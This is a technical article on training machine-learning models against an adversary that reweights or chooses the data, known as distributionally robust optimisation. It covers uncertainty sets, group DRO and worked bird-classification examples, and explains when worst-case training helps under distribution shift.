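# Training on adversarially chosen hard examples to improve generalisation under distribution shift

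## Training against an adversary that picks the data

Training on adversarially chosen examples is a family of machine-learning methods in which one procedure, the adversary, chooses the data that a model, the learner, trains on. The adversary is rewarded when the learner does badly on that data. Researchers hope that a learner that does well on the worst data the adversary can find will also do well on data unlike its training set. The adversary may be a few lines of code that change the weights on existing examples, or a neural network as large as the learner.

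### What ordinary training leaves open

A classifier that labels bird photographs, for example, might assign one probability to "waterbird" and another to "landbird". A loss function turns those probabilities into a number that measures how wrong the classifier was. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 3.0 when it is 0.05.

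Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is a photograph, y is its label and ℓ is the loss. The justification is that if the training photographs are a fair sample of those the classifier will be used on, a model's average loss on a large sample should be close to its average loss in use.

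Now suppose that most waterbirds in the training set are on water and most landbirds are on land, as in the Waterbirds dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The background then predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does. It is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. ERM has no term that penalises using such features, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes reliance on them as a frequent result of ERM.

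As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the training photographs have a mismatched background, such as a duck in a wood, and that there are only two models to choose from. One uses the background and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class that matches it. The other uses the bird's shape, which is harder to make out, and always assigns 0.8 to the correct class.

| Share of mismatched backgrounds | Average loss, background model | Average loss, shape model |
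|---|---|---|
| 5% (training set) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 0.22 |

ERM selects the background model by a small margin. This is the wrong choice once mismatched photographs exceed about 6% of the total, and a very bad one at 50%.

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on data from the new distribution. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In subpopulation shift, a spurious feature splits the data into a majority group that it predicts correctly and a minority group that it does not, as in the bird table. In domain shift, the test data come from a related but new source. The paper's example is a set of tissue images in which the training images come from three hospitals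 and the test images from a fourth, which may stain its slides differently.

### The minimax objective

Adversarial methods replace the average over the training set with a worst case:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The expectation in the objective is the learner's average loss on examples drawn from a distribution Q. The adversary maximises this average by choosing Q from the uncertainty set U, which contains all the distributions it is allowed to use. The learner chooses the parameters that minimise this worst-case average. This kind of training is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

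In the bird example, let U contain every mixture in which between 5% and 50% of backgrounds are mismatched. The background model's worst-case loss is 1.52 and the shape model's is 0.22, so the shape model is the minimax choice. If the shift doesn't occur, its average loss is 0.02 higher than the background model's.

How well this works depends mostly on U, the set of distributions the adversary can choose from. If U holds only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice and the objective reduces to ERM. If U is very large, Sagawa and colleagues point out, the learner optimises for implausible distributions and becomes too pessimistic to be useful. A low worst-case loss over U bounds the loss only for distributions inside U, so a classifier trained against every mixture of two backgrounds has no guarantee for photographs taken at night.

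### One round of the game

Few real learners come as a table with two columns. Training instead alternates between the two sides, a small step at a time. With an adversary that controls the mixture of photographs, one round goes like this:

1. The adversary picks data. It might raise the share of mismatched backgrounds in the next batch from 5% to 20%.
2. The learner makes its predictions, and the training code measures the loss. For a learner that still relies on backgrounds, the average goes from 0.20 to 0.64.
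3. That loss becomes the adversary's reward. Because one side gains exactly what the other loses, the game is zero-sum.
4. Both update. The learner changes its parameters in the direction that lowers its loss on this batch, and the adversary changes its own settings so that choices which earned a high reward become more likely.

Over many rounds, the learner should rely less on the background, because doing so now leads to high loss on mismatched photographs. Those photographs then raise the loss less, and the adversary has to find some other weakness that U allows it to exploit.

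In the formula, the learner first chooses θ, and the adversary then picks the worst Q for that θ. Alternating updates only approximate this order, since neither side finishes optimising before the other moves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) handles the order by splitting the objective into an inner maximisation, which finds bad inputs for the current network, and an outer minimisation, which trains the network. Each outer step runs the inner search first, replaces the original inputs with the ones it finds, and then does an ordinary training step. The quality of the procedure therefore depends on the inner search, because the learner's loss can look low only because a weak adversary missed the inputs on which the network does badly.

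### What the adversary can do, and how it learns to do it

An adversary can reweight examples, alter them or generate new ones. Reweighting leaves every photograph as it is and changes how much each counts. This is the most restricted power, since the adversary can never show the learner anything that is not already in the dataset. Altering starts from a real example and changes it within limits. Mądry and colleagues give the adversary a set S of permitted perturbations δ, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and move the maximum inside the expectation so that it applies to each example separately:

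$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

A generating adversary creates examples from scratch or from a short specification. In Dennis, Jaques and colleagues' *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), the adversary places the obstacles in a maze that the learner must then cross. A language model that writes exercises for another language model is also a generating adversary. Generation can produce the examples furthest from the training data, but it also gives the adversary the most freedom to produce useless ones.

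How the adversary improves its choice depends on whether the learner's loss is differentiable with respect to that choice. For pixels it is, and backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients through a neural network, calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The adversary then moves every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues repeat this step several times and pull the image back into the permitted set after each one. An adversary that chooses weights on groups needs no gradient through the network, because the average loss is a weighted sum and its derivative with respect to a group's weight is that group's loss. A generator can also follow the gradient, provided that its output is continuous and feeds straight into a differentiable learner and loss.

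A gradient cannot run through the sample to the adversary's parameters when the adversary makes discrete choices, such as whether a maze cell has a wall or which word to use, because these choices cannot change by a small amount. It also cannot run through a score that has no usable derivative, such as one from a program that marks an answer right or wrong. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, explain that a gradient through the sample requires both the path from parameters to sample and the function that scores the sample to be differentiable. They prove that for common discrete variables no estimator of this form is exact for every differentiable function.

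In those cases the adversary usually learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying choices and favouring those that earn high rewards. In the standard policy-gradient update, the adversary is a probability distribution p with parameters φ. An example z is sampled from p, and the reward R is the learner's loss on z. The update then moves φ a small step along R · ∇ log p(z), which makes z more likely in proportion to its reward. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward, so that choices with below-average rewards become less likely.

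The update needs only the value of R, not its derivative with respect to z, which makes it widely applicable but slow. The gradient estimate is correct on average but, as He and Wu note, often has high variance, so the adversary may need many samples to learn anything. Some methods instead replace a discrete choice with a smooth approximation and accept a biased gradient. Others don't use gradients at all. *RAISE* (2026) searches for difficult problem instances with an evolutionary algorithm because its learner is a program that can't be differentiated.

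### High loss has more than one cause

The adversary's reward rises with the learner's loss, but the learner can't always learn something useful from a high-loss example. Suppose the adversary picks three photographs, and the learner gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05 on each, so the loss is the same for all three. The first shows a duck in plain view on a forest floor. The second shows a sparrow in a wood, which an annotator mislabelled "waterbird". In the third, undergrowth hides a duck so completely that no classifier could recover the label from the pixels.

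The loss is 3.0 in all three cases, and the adversary gets the same reward for each, but the effects on the learner differ. The visible duck is hard but learnable, and it pushes the learner towards the bird's shape. The sparrow is mislabelled, so training on it teaches the learner something false. The hidden duck is impossible to identify, so the best any model can do is hedge, unless it memorises that particular photograph. Loss cannot distinguish these cases because cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the current learner gives to the recorded label, not on whether the label is right or whether a better model could have predicted it.

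This gets worse as training goes on. Once the learner has mastered the visible duck, that photograph no longer produces a high loss. The other two still do until the learner memorises them, so an adversary that selects for high loss will tend to drift towards bad data. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) identifies the same weakness in methods that pick high-loss points from a dataset. Discarding every high-loss example doesn't solve the problem. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) observes that hard and mislabelled examples share high loss, low confidence and late learning, so a filter built on any of these also removes correctly labelled examples that help define the boundary between the classes.

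Separating hard but learnable examples from mislabelled ones requires a second measurement. Mindermann and colleagues train a reference model on held-out data and subtract its loss from the learner's. The difference, called the reducible loss, is large where the learner fails and the reference model succeeds, and small for a wrong label that neither predicts. Under distribution shift this can fail, because the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training set and the reference model may well rely on backgrounds too. If it does, a clearly visible duck on an unusual background can score as low as a mislabelled sparrow. The method also gives low priority to unusual inputs, because it is designed to lower the loss on data like the training data.

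Generating adversaries meet the same three cases in other forms. A written exercise can come with a wrong answer key, which is a mislabelled example. For the impossible case, Dennis and colleagues give the plainest illustration: an adversary whose reward is simply the learner's failure has every incentive to wall off the goal of the maze. (They replace that reward with regret, the best achievable return minus the learner's.)

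A sealed maze is impossible for any learner, but a task is often called impossible only because a particular learner has not solved it yet. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) defines a problem as unsolvable for a model if the model gets it wrong in all of N attempts, so the label depends heavily on N. A learner that solves a task 2% of the time has about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of failing eight attempts in a row and about a 27% chance of failing 64. For this reason, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, insist on distinguishing "no reward observed" from "cannot be solved".

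In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) divide the problems that a model initially solves less than 10% of the time into those on which it improves with training, those that never earn a reward, and those that occasionally earn one but on which it barely improves. They call the last group unlearnable. Chakma and colleagues think that term is too strong and describe the group as slow to learn. Under either description, a low initial solve rate is a poor guide to how much training on a problem will help.

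### From Wald's rule to trained adversaries

The minimax objective is older than machine learning. Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. It is called maximin when results are measured as payoffs and minimax when they are measured as losses. Choosing the shape model by its worst row in the bird table applies this rule.

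The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea through operations research. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently proposed choosing the decision with the best expected result under a known probability distribution, an approach that underlies ERM. The distribution is seldom known, so in 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand and orders stock for the worst distribution that fits them. Soyster's robust optimisation of 1973 dropped probabilities and guarded against the worst single value in a set. Researchers neglected it until the late 1990s, when many found it too cautious because it treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely. DRO guards against the worst distribution in an uncertainty set. From 2013, researchers began to define this set as a neighbourhood around the observed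 data, with a radius that can shrink as more data arrive.

Machine learning adopted the minimax objective but changed the opponent. In the optimisation literature, the opponent is "nature", a figure of speech for whatever the decision-maker cannot control. Mądry and colleagues trace their objective back to Wald, but their opponent is an algorithm whose image perturbations stand in for the worst case. Dennis and colleagues used a second learning system as the opponent, with its own parameters and a reward that its designers have to choose.

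## Deciding whether worst-case training can help with the expected shift

Training against an adversary takes extra computation and usually costs some average performance, so it is worth working out beforehand when a low worst-case loss will carry over to new data. The basic argument takes one line. Let T be the test distribution, the one that produces the data in actual use. If T belongs to the uncertainty set U, the adversary could have chosen T, so the learner's loss on T cannot exceed its loss on the adversary's best choice:

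$$T \in U \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) adds that the minimax model has the smallest such bound.

A model with a smaller bound can still have a higher loss on the shift that actually happens. In the bird example, the shape model has the smaller bound but does slightly worse than the background model if no shift occurs. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the objective is not guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts milder than the worst case.

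### What the bound leaves out

Training only has a sample. Write Ŵ for the worst-case loss on the training set, W for the worst-case loss over the full distributions behind that sample, and L_T for the test loss. Then

$$L_T = \hat{W} + (W - \hat{W}) + (L_T - W)$$

The loss on the target distribution T is L_T = Ŵ + (W − Ŵ) + (L_T − W), where W is the worst-case population loss over the set U of distributions considered in training, and Ŵ is its estimate on the training data. Training lowers Ŵ, but this may well widen W − Ŵ, the gap between training and population loss. L_T − W is zero or negative if T is in U, but nothing in the argument limits it if T is outside U.

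The gap between training and population loss tends to be larger for a worst case than for an average, because the worst case may depend on very few examples. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues measured a 15.4-point difference between training and test accuracy in the smallest group for a strongly regularised group DRO model, against 1.0 point in the largest. For one family of uncertainty sets, Duchi and Namkoong derive how quickly the trained model's excess worst-case loss shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. For the smaller sets in the family, it shrinks like n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about four times the data. For one of the larger sets they test, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times the data.

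For shifts outside the set, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse a trained model does on T than the best model for T. For ERM, the bound includes the term L·d(P, T), where P is the training distribution, d is the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) and L limits how fast the loss can change with distance. For DRO over all distributions within radius r of P, the distance from T to the nearest distribution in the set replaces d(P, T). If T is at distance 3 from P and r is 2, the term falls from 3L to L.

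The DRO bound also contains a penalty that grows with r, and both bounds contain estimation error. Worst-case training can therefore help even if the set covers only part of the shift to T, and it can do more harm than good even if the set includes T. Because these are upper bounds, comparing them doesn't show which model will do better in a given case.

### The main uncertainty sets

A divergence ball contains every distribution Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ:

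$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right] \le \rho$$

Here q and p are the probabilities that Q and P give to an example, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio q/p is the adversary's weight on the example, and a weight of 1 means no change. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence (*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026). Q can only put probability where P already has some. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) describes this restriction as a serious limit for learning. With a divergence ball around a training set, the adversary can therefore only reweight the training examples.

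Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from a simpler rule, that no example's weight may exceed 1/α. According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026), the adversary's best reply is to put weight 1/α on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and zero on the rest. The worst-case loss is then the average over those highest-loss examples. With α = 0.1, the allowed weightings cover every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data, and nobody has to specify those subpopulations in advance.

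The objective also covers every other tenth of the data, including the tenth with the most labelling mistakes. It can be unstable too. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves that when losses have heavy tails, replacing one training example can change which of two models has the lower CVaR, and the probability of this may fall only polynomially as the sample grows.

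A Wasserstein ball contains the distributions reachable from P by moving probability a limited average distance. It can include images that are not in the training set, which, according to Duchi and Namkoong, makes the worst case hard to compute except in restricted settings. The choice of distance also matters a lot. Replacing a lake with a wood is a very large move in pixel distance, and a ball that allows it for every photograph also allows many images that show nothing recognisable.

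The last main type is the set of mixtures of groups, Q = Σ q_g P_g. The adversary chooses the proportions q_g but can't change P_g, the distribution within group g. The average loss is linear in the proportions, so, as Sagawa and colleagues note, it can always be maximised by putting all the weight on a single group. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for data from several sources, such as hospitals. It takes the input distribution from unlabelled target data and mixes only the sources' distributions of labels given inputs. The resulting set of distributions contains the target if the target's distribution of labels given inputs is one of these mixtures.

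### The weights that a KL penalty produces

Instead of a hard limit on divergence, the objective can charge the adversary for it. With weights w_i that average 1 over n examples, the adversary solves

$$\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i \ell_i \;-\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} w_i \log w_i$$

The subtracted sum is the KL divergence from equal weights, and λ is its price. To find the maximum, add a multiplier μ for the constraint on the average and set the derivative with respect to each w_i to zero:

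$$\ell_i - \lambda(\log w_i + 1) - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i \propto \exp(\ell_i/\lambda)$$

The objective is concave in the weights, so this is the maximum. If the learner gives the recorded labels of three photographs probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, the losses are 0.05, 0.69 and 3.00.

| Price λ | Share on loss 0.05 | Share on loss 0.69 | Share on loss 3.00 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
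| No adversary | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | 39% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 54% | 1.81 |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 87% | 2.66 |

At λ = 1, one photograph gets 87% of the weight and so supplies most of the training signal, even if its label is wrong. Substituting the weights back into the objective gives λ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ)), which approaches the average loss as λ grows and the largest single loss as λ goes to zero. The learner can minimise this expression directly, without a separate adversary. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach under the name tilted empirical risk minimisation.

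A hard limit on KL divergence gives the same exponential weights, except that the limit determines λ. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) use binary search to find the λ at which the divergence equals the limit.

### Small balls penalise the variance of the loss

For a small χ² ball the worst case has a familiar form. Let the ball have radius r, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)². The reweighting adds (1/n) Σ (w_i − 1)(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) to the average loss ℓ̄, and the ball limits the root-mean-square size of w_i − 1 to √(2r). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when each w_i − 1 is proportional to ℓ_i − ℓ̄. That gives

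$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \bar{\ell} + \sqrt{2r \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

provided that none of these weights is negative, which holds if r is small enough. For the three photographs above, the standard deviation is 1.26. A radius of 0.02 raises the average from 1.25 to 1.50 and moves the shares to 27%, 30% and 43%.

So training against a small ball amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on how unevenly the loss is spread over the examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derived this result to deal with sampling error rather than shift. A model whose losses vary a lot has a less reliable training average, and the penalty guards against this. In their experiments, the method improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones. Their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number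 of training examples, but protecting against a shift requires a fixed radius because the shift doesn't go away as the training set grows.

### When reweighting single examples changes nothing

Everything so far concerns the loss, but most people judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Hu and colleagues proved that ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over a divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary training error, except that classifiers whose worst-case error has reached 100% all tie. This makes divergence balls much less appealing when the goal is a low error rate.

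CVaR illustrates why worst-case error can rank classifiers in the same order as average error. Suppose the adversary may at most double any example's weight, so α = 0.5. It does the most damage by doubling the weight of every misclassified example and taking that weight from the others. A classifier with average error e then has worst-case error min(1, 2e). *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, min(1, e/α). An error of 5% becomes 10% and an error of 6% becomes 12%, so the order stays the same. The worst-case error depends only on the share of examples misclassified, whether the errors are spread evenly over the data or all fall on ducks in woods. Choosing hyperparameters by worst-case error over a divergence ball therefore selects the same model as choosing them by average validation error.

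DRO and ERM can produce different models when training uses cross-entropy or a similar loss in place of the error rate. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a model class that can represent any function, DRO over a divergence ball still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also prove that, with finite data and a model that outputs a single score, any model that DRO training converges to is one that ERM could also converge to with a steeper loss function, which gives relatively more weight to high-loss examples and is more sensitive to outliers. The resulting classifier may differ from ordinary ERM's, but there is no general reason to expect the difference to help under a shift.

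Their experiments support this. They made twelve comparisons using linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL limit of 0.5 and 50 random splits each. DRO over single examples had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve, and it beat ERM in only two when they reweighted the test data by class or subcategory as unfavourably as the KL limit allowed.

The equivalence holds only for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid it by picking one of several models at random for each prediction. If five models are each 90% accurate and at least four are right on every example, their CVaR error at α = 0.1 is 20%, compared with 100% for a single such model. The equivalence also doesn't carry over to Wasserstein balls. According to *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), the adversary's success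 there depends on how far examples lie from the decision boundary, so two classifiers with equal training error can have different worst cases. Nor does the argument apply when the loss itself matters, as in regression or when people use the predicted probabilities.

### How groups change the ranking

The equivalence depends on the adversary being free to weight each example separately. Suppose instead that a majority group makes up 90% of the data and a minority group 10%, and that all examples in a group must share one weight. The adversary can then raise the weight of the minority's errors only by also raising the weight of the minority's correct answers, so it matters which group the errors are in.

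Model A errs on 1% of the majority and 41% of the minority, which averages 5%. Model B errs on 6% of both.

| What the adversary may do | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 5% | 6% |
| Double the weight of any example | 10% | 12% |
| Double the weight of the minority group | 9% | 6% |
| Choose any mixture of the groups (group DRO) | 41% | 6% |

ERM selects A, and so does training against an adversary that can double the weight of individual examples. Tying the weights together reverses the choice, even though no weight can grow larger than before.

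The two models have the same average error when the minority makes up 12.5% of the data. If its share in use will stay between 10% and 12%, A is the better model, but group DRO selects B because its uncertainty set includes a population made up entirely of the minority. Hu and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far the proportions can move. For a small χ² ball on the proportions, their objective is the average error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error across groups, where δ is the radius. That standard deviation is 12 points for A and zero for B, so the objective favours B once δ exceeds about 0.007.

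In their experiments, this version had the lowest error under the worst reweighting of the groups in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On the Adult census data, with the classes as groups, worst-case error fell from 30.4% with ERM to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The evaluation used the same shift that the training had prepared for, so it confirms that the objective works within its set of shifts but does not test it on others.

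Group DRO can help only if the model makes mistakes on its training data. A network that fits every training example has no training error on either group, so group DRO cannot reduce one group's error by accepting more on the other.

### Making a shortcut unprofitable

The bound only covers distributions in U, but researchers often hope that a bird classifier trained against mixtures of two backgrounds will also recognise a duck on a runway. The argument is that worst-case training can change which features the learner uses. In the bird example, relying on the background gives a lower average loss than relying on the bird's shape while mismatched photographs make up less than about 6% of the total. If the adversary can raise the share above that, relying on the background gives the higher loss, and a learner that responds by switching to shape will also do better on runways, although no distribution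 in U included them. Guo and colleagues make a similar case for data from several sources, where the worst-case objective favours features that predict the label in all of them.

This argument is about the learner's incentives, and no theorem supports extending it beyond U. It also depends on several conditions. The training data must contain examples on which the shortcut fails, because reweighting can't help if there are no photographs of ducks in woods. The adversary must be able to raise the share of these examples far enough. If the limit were 5.5%, the learner would still gain by relying on the background. A better feature must be available to the learner, and using it must be easier than memorising the few photographs on which the shortcut fails. That feature must also keep working in the new setting. If all the waterbird photographs come from one camera, an adversary that controls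 only backgrounds will leave the learner free to use the camera's colour cast as a shortcut.

Experiments on spurious correlations give the argument some support. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) compares several methods on image data and reports that ERM does worst, with larger gains for methods that use labels for the spurious feature, such as group DRO. But retraining only the final layer of a trained network was also consistently competitive and sometimes better. This suggests that the useful feature is often already in the network. In that case, the remedy is to change how the classifier uses it, and worst-case training of the whole model may be unnecessary.

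*BiasFlow* (2026) cautions that a network's internal representation may still depend on the spurious attribute even when worst-group accuracy is high. For example, a model can encode the background of a bird photo and still classify all four combinations of bird and background correctly.

### Questions to answer before using the method

Whether worst-case training can help depends on whether the training set contains anything like the expected data. Reweighting can handle a change in proportions, but not a change in the relation between inputs and labels that no part of the training data shows. Shifts in real tabular data often seem to be of the second kind, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier findings that DRO is ineffective on them. The results in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) look similar.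 On its sepsis task, DRO's accuracy fell from 98.8% in distribution to 92.5% out of distribution, the same figures as for CatBoost, an ordinary method based on decision trees.

Breaking down an ERM model's loss by group takes little work and can show early whether there is a trade-off between groups. If one model is best on every group, ERM and DRO both choose it and differ only in sampling error. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) show that this happens in linear regression when the true relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

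For a classifier judged by its error rate, worst-case training nearly requires an uncertainty set that ties examples together, as groups do. These groups need not come from human labels, so the method may still be an option when no one can name them. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) cluster a pretrained model's internal representations within each class and treat the clusters as groups. Across five tabular benchmarks, this gave higher average worst-group accuracy than the other methods tested that had no group labels.

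Worst-case training requires choosing how large the uncertainty set should be, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the design of practical uncertainty sets an open problem. Outside information about the shift helps with this choice. Li and colleagues find that distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) suits cases where the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, because the set's radius can encode the size directly.

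Without such information, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) propose two heuristics for choosing the radius. The first is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, split them into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and keep the radius with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second is to tune the radius on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. Both use variation within the available data as a proxy for the expected shift, and the formal guarantee still covers only the set of distributions that the chosen radius defines.

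## Reweighting known groups

Group DRO avoids having to choose a radius. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of a fixed list of groups, so the main decision is which groups to list. The usual method pairs each label with each value of a suspected shortcut, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Training requires knowing the group of every example, but the model doesn't take the group as an input, so the group isn't needed once the model is in use.

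### One update of the weights

The adversary holds one weight per group, q_g, and the weights sum to 1. They usually start equal. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The training code draws a batch and computes the learner's average loss ℓ_g on the examples from each group.
2. The adversary multiplies each weight by exp(ηℓ_g), where η is its step size, and divides all the weights by their new total. This update is known as exponentiated gradient ascent.
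3. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g ℓ_g.

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta \ell_g)}{\sum_{h} q_h \exp(\eta \ell_h)}$$

Here is one update with invented losses and a step size of 1:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.25 |
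| Waterbird on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 4.95 | 0.51 |

The weighted loss rises from 0.70 to 1.08, and waterbirds on land now account for about three-quarters of it. The exponential arises for the same reason as in the previous section. The new weights maximise the weighted loss minus a KL penalty, but here the penalty measures distance from the previous weights instead of from equal weights.

Step sizes in practice are much smaller. With η = 0.01, the last weight in the table would move only from 0.25 to 0.252. But the updates compound, so each weight is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of that group's past losses. A hundred small steps with unchanged losses would give the same weights as the single large step above.

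An earlier version of the algorithm trained at each step on whichever group had the worst average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and replaced it with this gradual update. For convex losses, they prove that the gap to the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks like T^(−1/2) after T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence for them is experimental. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

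### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on three classification tasks. For the first, Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender, because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negations such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so they are the shortcut. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 pairs.

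The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO helped by 17 points on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. The paper nevertheless describes the two methods as performing similarly. Early stopping, which here means training for a small fixed number of passes through the data, produced the large differences.

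The comparison between the last two rows overstates the benefit of group DRO, because ERM performs poorly on the image datasets when stopped early. The early-stopped ERM model for Waterbirds classified only 7.1% of its worst group correctly even on the training set, so it had barely begun to learn that group. Compared with the better of the two ERM runs on each dataset, group DRO improves worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points. Its average accuracy is about 4, 3 and 1 points lower than that of fully trained ERM.

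### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to reweight

Every fully trained model in this experiment classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. If all four group losses are close to zero, so is every mixture of them. The factors exp(ηℓ_g) are then all about 1, so the weights stop changing, and the learner's gradient vanishes whatever weights the adversary chooses. The minimax objective has reached its minimum, but the model may still misclassify most new photographs of waterbirds on land.

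This can happen because a large network has enough capacity to memorise 56 photographs. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the effect in a small linear model. Its inputs are an easily learned shortcut, a reliable feature that is harder to learn, and 1,200 columns of random noise. When trained with ERM, the model uses the shortcut for the majority and the noise to recognise individual minority examples. The noise identifies those examples perfectly in training but doesn't help the model classify new ones.

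There is also a mathematical reason why weights can stop affecting the classifier. Logistic regression without regularisation, on data that a straight boundary can separate, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The training examples nearest to this boundary determine its position. Multiplying their losses by 2 or by 50 doesn't change which examples are nearest, so any positive weights eventually lead to the same classifier. This is proved only for linear models, though Idrissi and colleagues see similar behaviour in deep networks.

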